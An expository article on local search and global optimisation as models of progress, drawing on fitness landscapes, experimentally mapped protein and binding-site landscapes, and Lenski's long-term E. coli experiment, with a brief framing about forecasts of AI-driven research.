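# Local search and global optimisation as models of progress in evolution, science and AI research

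## What local search and global optimisation mean

Local search and global optimisation are two approaches to finding a good solution among many. Local search starts from an existing solution, tests others that differ only slightly from it, moves to one of them and repeats. Global optimisation looks for the best of all possible solutions. The terms come from mathematics and computer science, but biologists have pictured evolution in a similar way since the 1930s, and later writers applied the idea to scientific research and technology.

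Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend partly on whether local search or global optimisation better describes evolution and scientific discovery. If most discoveries come from small changes that somebody tried and kept, a machine that quickly makes and tests small changes could produce many discoveries. Such speed would help much less if discovery mostly needs leaps that no series of small improvements could replace. People who argue about this often use the same words to mean different things.

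### Spaces, neighbours and peaks

A search space is the set of all candidate solutions, such as every protein of a certain length or every order in which a salesman could visit twenty cities. Each candidate has a score and a neighbourhood, which is the set of solutions reachable from it in one step. A local peak is a solution better than all its neighbours. The global optimum is the best solution in the whole space. It is also a local peak, but most local peaks are not the global optimum.

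Hill climbing is the strictest local search, because it accepts only changes that score better. Its versions include steepest ascent, also known as greedy search, which always moves to the best neighbour, and random ascent, which moves to a randomly chosen better neighbour. Both end at a local peak.

What counts as "local" depends on what one step can change. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, illustrate this with the travelling salesman problem. If one step swaps two cities in the tour, a tour of N cities has N(N−1)/2 neighbours, or 190 for twenty cities. If one step can rearrange four cities, the possible tours stay the same but each has different neighbours, so a peak under the old rule may no longer be one.

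### Why not test everything?

Exhaustive search scores every candidate and keeps the best, so it is certain to find the global optimum, but it is practical only for tiny problems. If each site is either on or off, every extra site doubles the number of candidates. Durrett and Limic (2003) point out in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* that 96 sites give more than 10^28 candidates. A computer that scored a billion per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to score them all. Each position in a protein can hold any of 20 amino acids, so a chain of 100 has about 10^130 variants.

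Cleverer methods help only sometimes, because finding the global optimum is NP-hard in general. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) starts from this standard result. NP-hard means that no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Some landscapes have a structure that a global method can exploit. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built one in which the sites interact in a sparse, chain-like pattern. Known non-local algorithms solve problems of this kind efficiently, but a hill climber that starts from one particular point needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of sites, whichever uphill route it takes. Hill climbing can therefore fail without ever getting stuck, because the climb takes too long.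 However, the non-local algorithms need a full list of which sites interact and how strongly, which an experimenter facing an unfamiliar phenomenon does not have.

If a search has not covered the space systematically, there may be no way to tell whether the best solution it has found is the global optimum, according to the section *Local Search for Optimization* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*. Anyone who says that evolution or a laboratory has reached the best possible solution therefore needs evidence from outside the search.

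### An example with three sites

A gene with three sites, each off (0) or on (1), has eight possible genotypes (genetic make-ups). Each step switches one site. The fitness values in this example are invented.

| Genotype | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1.0 | 100, 010 |
| 100 | 1.3 | none |
| 010 | 1.1 | 110, 011 |
| 001 | 0.9 | 000, 101, 011 |
| 110 | 1.2 | 100, 111 |
| 101 | 1.1 | 100, 111 |
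| 011 | 1.4 | 111 |
| 111 | 1.6 | none |

Steepest ascent from 000 moves to 100, the best of the three neighbours, and stops there because 110 and 101 are both lower. It never reaches the global optimum, 111, which is two steps from 100.

Random ascent does better on average. From 000 it moves with equal chance to 100, where it gets stuck, or to 010. From 010 it moves with equal chance to 011 or 110. The only uphill step from 011 is to 111. From 110 it moves uphill with equal chance to 111 or 100. The chance of reaching 111 is therefore 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2), or 3/8.

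The trap exists because the sites interact, so the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Geneticists call this epistasis. Starting from 100, switching on the second site alone lowers fitness by 0.1 and switching on the third alone lowers it by 0.2, but switching on both raises it by 0.3. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains a pair of mutations like this, in which each turns the other from harmful to helpful.

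A search stuck at 100 can escape in several ways, one of which is to take larger steps. If a single step can switch two sites, 111 becomes a neighbour of 100, and 100 is no longer a local peak, even though the fitness values are unchanged.

Another is random restart, which begins again from a random genotype whenever a climb ends. Steepest ascent reaches 111 from six of the eight starting points, so each restart succeeds with probability 3/4, and two restarts both fail with probability 1/16. But each restart discards the progress made in the previous climb.

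Simulated annealing continues from its current position and sometimes moves to a worse one. It picks a neighbour at random and moves there if the score is better. If the score is worse by d, it moves with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the programmer lowers during the search. At T = 0.1, it accepts a proposed step from 100 down to 110 with probability 0.37, and from 110 it can climb to 111. At T = 0.01, it accepts the same step about once in 22,000 proposals. Slow cooling favours ending at 111 because any step away from 111 lowers the score by at least 0.2, while the smallest drop from 100 is only 0.1.

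Which method works best depends on the shape of the search space. According to the same textbook's section *Randomized Algorithms*, restarts work well in a space with a few broad basins. In a jagged space, a restarted search soon gets stuck on another small bump, but a few random steps are enough to get off it. In practice, people try several methods to see which works best. Taking the largest available gain at each step is not always best either. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a class of single-peaked landscapes that random ascent and simulated annealing always climb quickly, while steepest ascent needs exponentially many steps on some of them.

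### Wright's landscape and Kauffman's model

The American geneticist Sewall Wright presented the landscape picture at a genetics congress in 1932. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*, recounts that the organiser, Wright's mentor E. M. East, worried that biologists would not understand the idea without drawings. In a fitness landscape, each genotype is a place, genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours, and height represents reproductive success. Wright calculated that even a modest estimate of the number of genes implied more combinations than there are particles in the universe, so any population occupies a tiny part of the space.

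Wright was certain that the landscape had an enormous number of peaks. He wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie beyond valleys of lower fitness. He saw the problem of evolution as how a species gets from lower peaks to higher ones. His proposed answer, the shifting balance theory, relied on chance changes in small, partly separate populations.

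Pigliucci thinks that the picture has misled biologists. By Wright's own figures, the landscape has about 9,000 dimensions. The contour lines in his drawing do not measure anything, because genotypes cannot be laid out on a flat map so that each sits only beside its one-mutation neighbours. In the 1990s the theorist Sergey Gavrilets argued that landscapes with very many dimensions behave quite differently from three-dimensional hills. On this view, populations may not need to cross valleys, because they may be able to go round them. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about mountains, but it does not show that real landscapes lack traps. Biologists have to measure that, as they have since done for a few proteins.

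Kauffman's NK model, from the late 1980s, replaced the drawing with something that theorists could calculate. A genotype has N on/off sites, and its fitness is the average of N contributions:

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Each site's contribution depends on its own state and the states of K other sites. For each site, the modeller fills in a table of random numbers, with one entry for every combination of those K + 1 states. With 96 sites and K = 1, 384 random numbers determine the heights of all 2^96 genotypes.

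K controls the ruggedness of the landscape, or how many local peaks it has. At K = 0 the sites do not interact and each has one better state, so there is a single peak, which hill climbing always reaches. At K = N − 1 every mutation gives every site a new random contribution to fitness, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitness. A genotype on this random landscape is a peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours. This happens with probability 1/(N+1), so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N+1), which is two for three sites, as in the example above, and about 50,000 for twenty.

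Even a little interaction between sites produces many peaks. Durrett and Limic simulated 1,000 landscapes with N = 96 and K = 1, and the number of peaks ranged from 128 to more than 30 million. In a larger simulation, with 256 sites, a typical local peak differed from the global optimum at only 40 to 75 sites, whereas two random genotypes would differ at 128 on average. Higher peaks were closer to the optimum. A search on a mildly rugged landscape can therefore get stuck on a local peak and still match the global optimum at most sites. Local search does worse when interaction is heavy. Kauffman and Levin found that, for a wide class of systems, the peaks within reach fall closer to the average fitness of the whole space as the things under selection become more complex.

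### Why improvements become rarer

Improvements become rarer during a climb. If a genotype on a random landscape is fitter than half of all the others, about half of its neighbours are fitter than it is. A random step to one of these fitter neighbours lands, on average, halfway between the current rank and the top, so about a quarter of the new neighbours are fitter still. After another such step, about an eighth are. If mutations arrive at random, the average number of trials needed to find the next improvement therefore doubles with each step, from two to four to eight.

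The walk ends when no fitter neighbour is left. If each step halves the number of fitter neighbours, a genotype with N neighbours runs out after roughly log₂N steps. Kauffman and Levin present this estimate as an upper bound, since it ignores luck. Each step actually multiplies the remaining share of fitter neighbours by a random number between 0 and 1. That number averages 1/2, but lucky steps that leave almost no fitter neighbours shorten the walk, and the natural logarithm of the share falls by 1 per step on average. The expected length is therefore close to the natural logarithm of N, or about 7 steps when N is a thousand and 14 when it is a million. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) gives the same figure.

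The length of a walk depends heavily on how each step is chosen. On a random landscape with N sites, steepest ascent takes about 1.7 steps on average, whatever the value of N, while a walk that always picks the smallest gain takes about N/2. Nowak and Krug also calculate that steepest ascent ends slightly higher than random ascent on such landscapes, the reverse of what happened with the three sites. Short climbs result from ruggedness, and on a smooth landscape a walk can take as many steps as there are sites.

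Kauffman and Levin compared the theory with the immune system, which improves its antibodies through mutation and selection during an infection. The relevant stretch of DNA has roughly 1,000 one-mutation neighbours, so the theory implies at most about ten steps. The available data showed six to eight changes. They were cautious about this match because biologists had rarely observed the intermediate antibodies and some had counted around thirty changes.

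Larger steps do not remove the slowdown. A search that jumps so far that the new height is unrelated to the old one cannot get stuck on a peak, but the wait for the next improvement still doubles each time. The number of improvements after G generations is about log₂G, so ten improvements take about a thousand generations and twenty take about a million. Kauffman and Levin found nearly this pattern when they randomly rearranged travelling salesman's tours of 100 cities. In further simulations, two or three changes at once kept producing improvements after single changes had stalled, but four did worse than three, and the longest jumps did worse still. Their explanation is that a long jump makes no use of the good hill the search has already found.

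Slowing progress is therefore weak evidence about what kind of search is going on. Progress slows both for a hill climber near a local peak and for a search that jumps at random across the whole space. The slowdown doesn't show that the global optimum is near in either case.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that evolution or science "is just local search" may mean that it moves in small steps or that it ends up below the global optimum. They may also be assuming that a fixed global optimum exists. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

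On a smooth landscape, one-site changes lead straight to the best genotype, so small steps do not imply a bad outcome. Large steps can also end in a poor result, as the failed restarts in the three-site example show. To show that a process moves locally, one has to compare successive solutions and see how much changed between them. Finding a better solution is enough to show that the process ended below the global optimum. Falling short of that optimum may not matter much to the organism. Pigliucci questions why Wright treated reaching higher peaks as the central problem, since selection may only weed out what is not good enough to survive.

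The assumption most often left unstated is that the optimum is fixed, and in biology it is often false. Kauffman and Levin warned at the outset that the landscape shifts with the environment, and that a genotype's fitness can depend on how common it is and on what other species are doing. Biologists now call a landscape whose heights change over time a fitness seascape. Parks and colleagues write fitness as a function of genotype and the state of the environment, such as the concentration of a drug in a patient's body. A population may keep up with the moving peak if the environment changes slowly, but may lag behind or die out if it changes fast.

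A changing landscape can also free a search that was stuck. Suppose a change in the weather raises the fitness of 110 from 1.2 to 1.35. The genotype 100 is then no longer a peak, and a population there can climb through 110 to 111 without making a longer jump or losing fitness. If the old weather returns, the population stays at 111.

In science, discoveries can change the goals themselves. Before Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895, no one could have ranked research projects by how well they used them, and a list of the best possible experiments drawn up in 1890 would have left out much of what physicists wanted to know ten years later. Models that treat research approaches as places on a landscape usually hold the heights fixed, which makes the models easier to study but leaves out these changes in goals. If the heights depend on what people have already found, there may be no global optimum.

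Before calling a search local or global, we need to know how large one step is, what scores it, and how the search leaves a peak. This applies whether the case is a protein, a laboratory notebook or a program that edits its own training code.

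## Evolving antibiotic resistance one mutation at a time

Beta-lactamases are enzymes that protect bacteria by breaking down penicillin and related antibiotics. One of them, TEM-1, gives almost no protection against cefotaxime, a later drug in the same family, but five mutations in its gene together make bacteria highly resistant. Mutations usually arise one at a time, so a population that ends up with all five has to pass through intermediate versions of the gene. Selection favours each step only if the new version does better than the last.

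For *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006), Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues built every intermediate version of an antibiotic-resistance enzyme and measured how much resistance each one gave. They found that a population can always reach the most resistant version through single mutations that each increase resistance, but only by a few routes.

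### Five mutations in 120 orders

Four of the mutations change an amino acid in the enzyme. Their names (A42G, E104K, M182T and G238S) give the old amino acid, its position and the new one, so G238S puts serine in place of glycine at position 238. The fifth, g4205a, lies outside the protein-coding part of the gene and raises the gene's activity about 2.5-fold. Since each mutation can be absent or present, there are 2^5 = 32 versions of the gene. Weinreich and colleagues put each version into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and found the lowest concentration of cefotaxime that stopped growth. It was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre for the original gene and 4,100 for the gene with all five mutations, an increase by a factor of about 47,000. The paper's headline figure for the increase, about 100,000, is based on earlier work.

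Five mutations can arrive in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each order is a path of five steps. Biologists call a path accessible if fitness never falls along it. Weinreich and colleagues were stricter and required every step to raise resistance. Of the 120 paths, 18 met this requirement.

No population gets stuck, however. The version with all five mutations has the highest resistance, and each of the other 31 has at least one neighbour with higher resistance. The landscape therefore has a single peak, and a hill climber always reaches this global optimum. (Some single-peaked landscapes with many sites take impractically long to climb, but five sites are too few for that.) So finding that most paths are closed does not show that evolution gets trapped at a version with low resistance.

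### Why the order matters

The paths close because some mutations help only in certain company. M182T and G238S are an example:

| Cefotaxime resistance (micrograms per millilitre) | Without M182T | With M182T |
|---|---|---|
| Without G238S | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| With G238S | 1.4 | 32 |

In the original gene, M182T slightly lowers measured resistance, but the drop is too small to distinguish from no effect. When the gene already has G238S, M182T raises resistance 23-fold. The statistical evidence for this reversal is stronger in a gene that already has A42G and E104K, where M182T lowers resistance from 1.4 to 0.80 without G238S and raises it from 2,100 to 2,900 with G238S. Geneticists call such a reversal sign epistasis.

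The biochemistry explains most of this. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes it more stable and less likely to clump, but slightly less active. M182T therefore helps little without G238S, when the enzyme is already stable but barely breaks down the drug, and helps a lot once G238S has made the enzyme active but fragile.

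G238S raised resistance in all 16 combinations of the other four mutations, by a factor of about 1,000 on average. E104K raised it in 15 combinations, A42G in 12, and M182T and g4205a in 8 each. If every mutation had raised resistance in every combination, all 120 paths would have been open to natural selection.

### The probability of a path

Some of the 18 open paths are more likely than others. To estimate the probability of each path, Weinreich and colleagues assumed that beneficial mutations are rare and strongly favoured, so that each new mutation either spreads through the whole population or disappears before the next one arises. The population then behaves like a single climber, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In their simplest model, every mutation that raises resistance is equally likely to be the next to spread.

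Only two mutations improve the original gene, E104K and G238S, so G238S comes first with probability 1/2. Three mutations then help (A42G, E104K and M182T), and E104K comes next with probability 1/3. After that there is only one improvement at each step: A42G, then M182T, then g4205a. The probability of the whole path is

1/2 × 1/3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/6.

This path is the most likely of the 18. If A42G comes second instead of E104K, three mutations rather than one help at the third step, and the probability that E104K comes third is 1/3. That path has a probability of only 1/18, although it differs from the most likely path only in the order of two mutations.

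Four paths account for half of all outcomes in this model. In a more realistic model, where mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, two paths do. Steepest ascent would always take the most likely path. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that replaying the evolution of proteins "might be surprisingly repetitive".

### Allowing other kinds of step

The count of 18 depends on which steps are allowed. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy, 2009) repeats the count under looser rules that allow neutral steps, which leave resistance unchanged, double steps, which make two mutations at once, and reversals, which undo an earlier mutation.

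| Steps allowed | Open paths without reversals | Open paths with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Single improvements only | 18 | 27 |
| Single improvements and neutral steps | 78 | 629 |
| Single and double improvements | 147 | 4,800 |

Most of the added paths are improbable, so they don't overturn the original finding. Roy measured "repeatability", the probability that two populations follow exactly the same path. If path i has probability pᵢ, both populations take it with probability pᵢ², so repeatability is the sum of these squares. It is 7.8% for the original 18 paths in the simple model. If a neutral mutation is 1% as likely to spread as a beneficial one, there are 78 paths but repeatability falls only to 7.4%. If double mutations are 1% as likely as single ones, it falls to 6.6%.

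Repeatability drops much further when neutral or double steps are common. It is 1.9% if neutral mutations are as likely to spread as beneficial ones, and 3.6% if double mutations are 5% as likely as single ones. A neutral mutation's chance of spreading, relative to a beneficial one, is roughly 1/(2Nₑs), where Nₑ is the effective population size and s is the advantage of the beneficial mutation. Neutral steps therefore matter in small populations or under weak selection. Double steps become more likely when selection is intermittent. For example, if patients take an antibiotic in separate courses, bacteria can accumulate mutations between courses, and the strain that dominates in the next course may differ from the previous dominant strain at two sites.

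The finding of Weinreich and colleagues thus holds best where selection is strong and steady. Even there, evolution is "repetitive" only in a relative sense, because two populations usually take different paths. The chance that they take the same path is 7.8%, compared with 0.8% if all 120 orders were equally likely. It rises to about 21% if mutations with larger benefits spread more readily.

The TEM study also allowed only two states at each site, while a position in a protein can hold any of 20 amino acids. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016), Wu, Dai and colleagues examined all 20 at each of four sites in GB1, a small bacterial protein domain that binds antibodies, giving 160,000 variants. They measured most of these in the test tube and estimated the rest with a statistical model.

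Wu and colleagues studied pairs of mutations that are harmful separately but helpful together, like the pair that trapped the search in the three-site example. A population can sometimes get round such a pair by changing the first site to a third amino acid, making the desired change at the second site, and then changing the first site again to the amino acid it needs. Each step can be uphill even though both direct routes start downhill. Of about 20,000 blocked pairs they sampled, more than 40% had at least one detour of this kind, while fewer than 20% had a detour through a temporary mutation at another site.

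Across the whole GB1 landscape, steepest ascent leads from 99% of variants to one of 15 peaks that are fitter than the natural protein. Many of the fitter variants can be reached from the natural protein only by indirect paths. The main analysis lets any amino acid replace any other in one step, but a change to one letter of DNA allows only some of these replacements, so the indirect paths are probably harder to follow in nature. For the other blocked pairs, changing the amino acid did not provide a way round.

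### Mapping thousands of variants

Later experiments mapped enough variants to show how often a climb stops at a low fitness peak. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) studied dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to grow and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. In the bacterium's chromosome, they edited nine neighbouring DNA letters that encode three of the enzyme's amino acids. Nine letters with four possibilities each give 4^9 = 262,144 variants. They grew these together in a dose of trimethoprim too low to kill the natural strain, and used DNA sequencing to count each variant before and after growth. Variants that became more common were fitter. Six parallel cultures gave fitness values for 99.7% of the variants.

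The enzyme did not work in 93% of the variants. Papkou and colleagues excluded the broken variants whose neighbours were all broken too, leaving a connected landscape of about 135,000 variants. It has 514 peaks, about as many as they would expect if fitness values were random. Most of them, 408, are less fit than the natural gene.

Most simulated populations still avoided the poor peaks. Papkou and colleagues ran a million adaptive walks from random starting points, and 76.5% ended on one of the 74 high peaks, where resistance is at least 100 times that of the natural gene. These walks averaged between five and six steps. In more detailed simulations, with many competing variants in each population, the figure was 73.1%.

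The high peaks are easy to reach because they have large basins of attraction. A peak's basin is the set of variants from which some uphill path leads to it. The typical high peak has a basin that covers 69% of the landscape, while the typical low peak can be reached from just 28 variants. The middle of the three amino acids explains much of this difference. A good enzyme needs aspartic or glutamic acid there, and 78% of the walks began by acquiring one of the two. That change brings a large gain and puts the population within reach of many high peaks.

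Direct paths in this landscape are blocked about as often as the TEM study would suggest. For variants in a high peak's basin and five mutations from the peak, 21% of the shortest paths go uphill all the way, against 15% for TEM. Climbing is still easy because there are so many paths. The average variant has about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and only about two to low ones. Weinreich and colleagues had asked how a population reaches one particular genotype. Few routes lead there, and it is much easier to evolve resistance in general than any one resistant genotype.

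### Binding sites are harder to climb

The same research group's results are less encouraging for DNA that controls genes. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to a short stretch of DNA, its binding site, and turns nearby genes up or down. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* (2024), Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner varied eight letters of a binding site for TetR, a transcription factor that switches off a tetracycline resistance gene. They placed the site in front of a gene for a fluorescent protein, so cells glowed less when TetR bound more strongly. They then sorted the cells by brightness and sequenced the DNA in each group. Their 2026 paper, *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, presents maps for CRP, Fis and IHF, which each regulate many *E. coli* genes.

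Height on these four maps represents the strength of regulation, and the simulations assume that stronger regulation means higher fitness. A peak counts as high if it regulates more strongly than the natural binding site. The researchers shuffled the measured values among the variants and recounted the peaks to see how many would arise by chance.

| Landscape | Variants | Peaks | Average peaks after shuffling | High peaks | Walks ending on a high peak |
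|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR | 135,178 | 514 | similar, by calculation | 74 | 76.5% |
| TetR site | 17,765 | 2,092 | 2,721 | 58 | 20% |
| CRP site | 31,975 | 2,154 | 2,308 | 61 | 10% |
| Fis site | 43,222 | 2,312 | 2,405 | 172 | 15% |
| IHF site | 41,325 | 2,453 | 2,373 | 199 | 13% |

The peak counts for the binding sites are probably too high, because a variant can look like a peak when its fitter neighbours were never measured. Eight letters allow 65,536 variants, and reliable measurements exist for only 27% of them in the TetR map and about half to two-thirds in the others. On a complete random landscape, where every site has 24 neighbours, one variant in 25 would be a peak, compared with about one in eight in the TetR map. The shuffled maps have the same gaps, so they are a fairer comparison than the raw count. By that comparison, the TetR landscape is somewhat smoother than chance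 and the other three are hardly smoother at all.

The walks did better than chance, reaching high peaks on the 2026 maps almost three times as often as on shuffled versions, but at least 85% of them still ended on a peak no better than the natural site. The outcome also depended heavily on the starting point. Westmann and colleagues ran 1,000 walks from each of 15,000 starting sites on each map, and between 71% and 77% of the starting sites never led to a high peak, compared with 21% for DHFR. Most populations on the 2026 maps therefore get stuck as Wright feared, while most DHFR populations do not.

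Part of the disagreement comes from using the natural site as the threshold for success. The natural Fis and IHF sites score 0.97 and 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, so a walk can end on a very strong site and still count as a failure. This can't explain the CRP result, because the natural CRP site scores 0.71 and only 10% of walks beat it. The role of a single position in DHFR probably explains more of the disagreement. Nearly every good DHFR variant has one of two similar amino acids there, and acquiring either brings a large gain early in the climb. In the 2026 maps, more than 60% of the interactions between mutation pairs show sign epistasis, so an early gain is a poorer guide to where the high peaks are.

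The number of peaks is therefore a poor predictor of how easily a population can climb. DHFR and CRP both have about as many peaks as random landscapes do, but walks succeed more than seven times as often on DHFR as on CRP. The size of the good peaks' basins is a better predictor.

### How much of a genome these maps cover

All of these maps cover a few sites of one gene or one binding site. Kell and Roberts (2026), in *How far can you go?*, show why complete maps of whole proteins are infeasible. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 single mutants and 16 million double mutants, and their formula gives about 31 billion triple mutants. They argue that landscapes are regular enough for a statistical model trained on 100,000 to a million measured variants to predict the unmeasured ones reasonably well. Such a model would extend the maps, but its errors could hide the unusual interactions that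 create traps.

The researchers also chose sites they knew to be important, and other sites might behave differently. Papkou and colleagues expect more open paths in genes that tolerate more change, and fewer where amino acids interact even more tightly, as in the active centre of an enzyme. Baheti, Raj and Saini (2025) re-analysed the DHFR data in *Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape* and found that the global peak becomes less accessible as the mapped region grows. This is weak evidence because, according to the journal's assessment, the analysis ignored measurement noise and used arbitrary cutoffs. It is also compatible with the original finding, because DHFR walks from a single starting point typically reached about 30 different high peaks, so a population can do well without finding the global optimum.

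### How populations leave a peak

A peak on a map of eight or nine DNA letters may not be a peak in the living organism, which has millions of other letters that can change. If one of those changes is an improvement, the population can keep climbing. The GB1 detours show the same effect on a small scale, since some blocked pairs are no longer blocked once the map includes more amino acids. Detours mattered little in the DHFR landscape, which already had many direct uphill paths. On the 2026 maps, uphill paths to peaks were on average 1.5 to 1.8 steps longer than the shortest route.

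Neutral mutations change a population's genotypes without changing its fitness. Many genotypes produce the same phenotype, such as the same folded molecule, and single mutations often connect them into a network. A population can drift through this network until it is one mutation away from a fitter phenotype. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, worked out how much this helps if each phenotype has a random fitness. The rule for single genotypes on a random landscape carries over, so a network that borders ε other phenotypes is a peak with probability 1/(ε + 1). Drifting therefore helps most when the network borders many different phenotypes, and even a large network offers little escape if its neighbours are all alike.

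Random drift can also carry a small population downhill. In a large population, selection almost always removes a slightly harmful mutation, but in a small one the mutation can spread by luck. Wright built his shifting balance theory on this, imagining a species divided into many small groups. Drift takes one group down into a valley, selection then takes it up a higher peak on the other side, and migrants from that group spread its genes through the rest of the species.

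The simulations partly support the first two stages. On the CRP map, the share of walks that reached high peaks rose from 10% in populations of typical *E. coli* size to 18% in populations of 100. The share also rose for Fis, from 15% to 20%, and for IHF, from 13% to 21%. But Westmann and colleagues found no such pattern for TetR, where the share was 20% for populations of 100 million, 25% for 100,000 and 20% for 100. Population size also made little difference for DHFR. Drift seems to help most where populations would otherwise get stuck, though most small populations still did not reach a high peak there.

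Wright's critics have mainly doubted that the whole process is common in nature. His contemporary R. A. Fisher thought that selection in large populations was enough to explain adaptation. In 1997 the biologists Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli reviewed the evidence and accepted that drift can sometimes move a population between peaks, but they found little sign that all three stages work together. They especially doubted the last stage, because a combination of genes that works well in one group tends to break up when migrants breed with other groups. If Gavrilets is right that populations can go round valleys in spaces with many dimensions, Wright's solution is also unnecessary. The DHFR map fits that argument better than the 2026 maps do.

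Recombination, which mixes genes from different individuals, can produce a genotype on the other side of a fitness valley without passing through the low-fitness genotypes in between. *Recombination and peak jumping* (Crona, 2018) gives an example with four sites. The original genotype is 0000, the global peak is 1111, and 1100 and 0011 are lower peaks. All the genotypes with three mutations have low fitness, so a population on either lower peak is stuck. But if 1100 and 0011 recombine, an offspring can inherit the first half of 1100 and the second half of 0011, which makes 1111 in one step.

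The new genotype also has to survive further mixing. Suppose that a share r of individuals recombine in each generation, that the best genotype has fitness w₁ and that the next best has w₂. The best genotype multiplies by at least w₁(1 − r), because those that do not recombine stay intact. All the others together multiply by at most w₂(1 + r). The best genotype is therefore expected to spread if

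r < (w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂).

If the combination is 10% fitter than the next best, the recombination rate r has to be below 0.1/2.1, or about 5%. Rare recombination is safest because it creates the combination without constantly breaking it up.

Crona suggests that TEM-50, a resistant relative of TEM-1 with four mutations, may lie on a landscape like this. Doctors have found TEM-1, all four single mutants, two complementary double mutants and TEM-50 in patients, but none of the triple mutants. This is only a hint, because the triple mutants may be unfit or may just not have been found. Crona sees limited support for Wright's view that divided populations sometimes adapt better, since separate groups can settle on different peaks and later mix, and the final jump does not require drift through a valley.

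A change in the environment can remove a peak. Papkou and colleagues note that two of the amino acid changes that occur on high DHFR peaks also protect against a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, but a third does not. Populations that look equally successful under the original drug would therefore evolve in different directions if doctors switched to the new one. For TetR, the environment determines whether strong repression is useful at all. It spares the cell from making a burdensome protein while tetracycline is rare, but gives no benefit when the drug is always present. The maps hold such conditions fixed, whereas bacteria in a patient or in soil meet changing mixtures of drugs and doses.

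## Bacteria that keep improving after decades

The maps of enzymes and binding sites cover only a few sites at a time, so they can't show whether a whole organism ever runs out of improvements. The American biologist Richard Lenski began a relevant experiment on 24 February 1988, when he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. The bacteria have lived under the same conditions ever since. *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap* put their age at over 70,000 generations. They passed 80,000 in 2024 and are still getting fitter.

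### Twelve flasks

Each population lives in 10 millilitres of liquid with a small amount of glucose. Every day a researcher moves 1% of the liquid, containing about 5 million cells, to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply about 100-fold, to about 500 million, until the glucose runs out. That takes six to seven doublings, so a year adds about 2,400 generations.

Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population. They can later revive the frozen cells and compete evolved bacteria against their ancestors. They mix the two in one flask, tell them apart by a genetic marker that changes the colour of their colonies, and count both before and after a day of growth. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. If the evolved bacteria multiply 180-fold while the ancestors multiply 20-fold, the fitness of the evolved bacteria is ln 180 / ln 20, or about 1.73.

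### A curve without a ceiling

Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as the theory of adaptive walks would predict. For years it looked as if the curve might level off. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, compared two formulas for fitness w after t generations:

- a hyperbola, w = 1 + at/(t + b), which approaches a ceiling of 1 + a
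- a power law, w = (1 + bt)^a, which has no ceiling

The power law fitted the first 50,000 generations better than the hyperbola did. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both formulas to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements closely, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low. In direct competition, bacteria from generation 50,000 beat bacteria from generation 40,000 on average. Lenski and colleagues extended the measurements to 60,000 generations in 2015, and the power law still did better.

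In the published fit, a is about 0.095 and b is about 0.005. The formula then gives a fitness of about 1.46 after 10,000 generations, 1.70 after 50,000, 1.81 after 100,000 and only about 4.7 after 2.5 billion. It can't hold forever, because a cell needs some minimum time to copy itself, but no ceiling is visible in the data.

Other measurements also indicate that the bacteria have not stopped adapting. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations*, sequenced the frozen samples and found new mutations spreading throughout the 60,000 generations. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, disrupted genes one at a time in bacteria from different stages of the experiment. Disruptions that caused large improvements were much rarer in the later bacteria, but some disruptions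 were still beneficial.

A population can stop improving for a while without having reached a peak. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2021) models a large population with rare mutations. The population spends most of its time at what the paper calls a saddle point, where beneficial mutations are possible but none has yet established itself. Once one does, it takes over in roughly (ln N)/s generations, where N is the population size and s is the mutation's advantage. For 5 million cells and an advantage of 10%, that is about 150 generations. In Lenski's populations, unlike in the model, several beneficial mutations often compete at once.

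### Learning to eat citrate

The flasks also contain citrate, another possible food, which is much more plentiful than the glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot use citrate when oxygen is present, because it does not make the protein that brings citrate into the cell. After about 31,500 generations, some cells in one of the twelve populations began to eat it. That population later grew several times larger.

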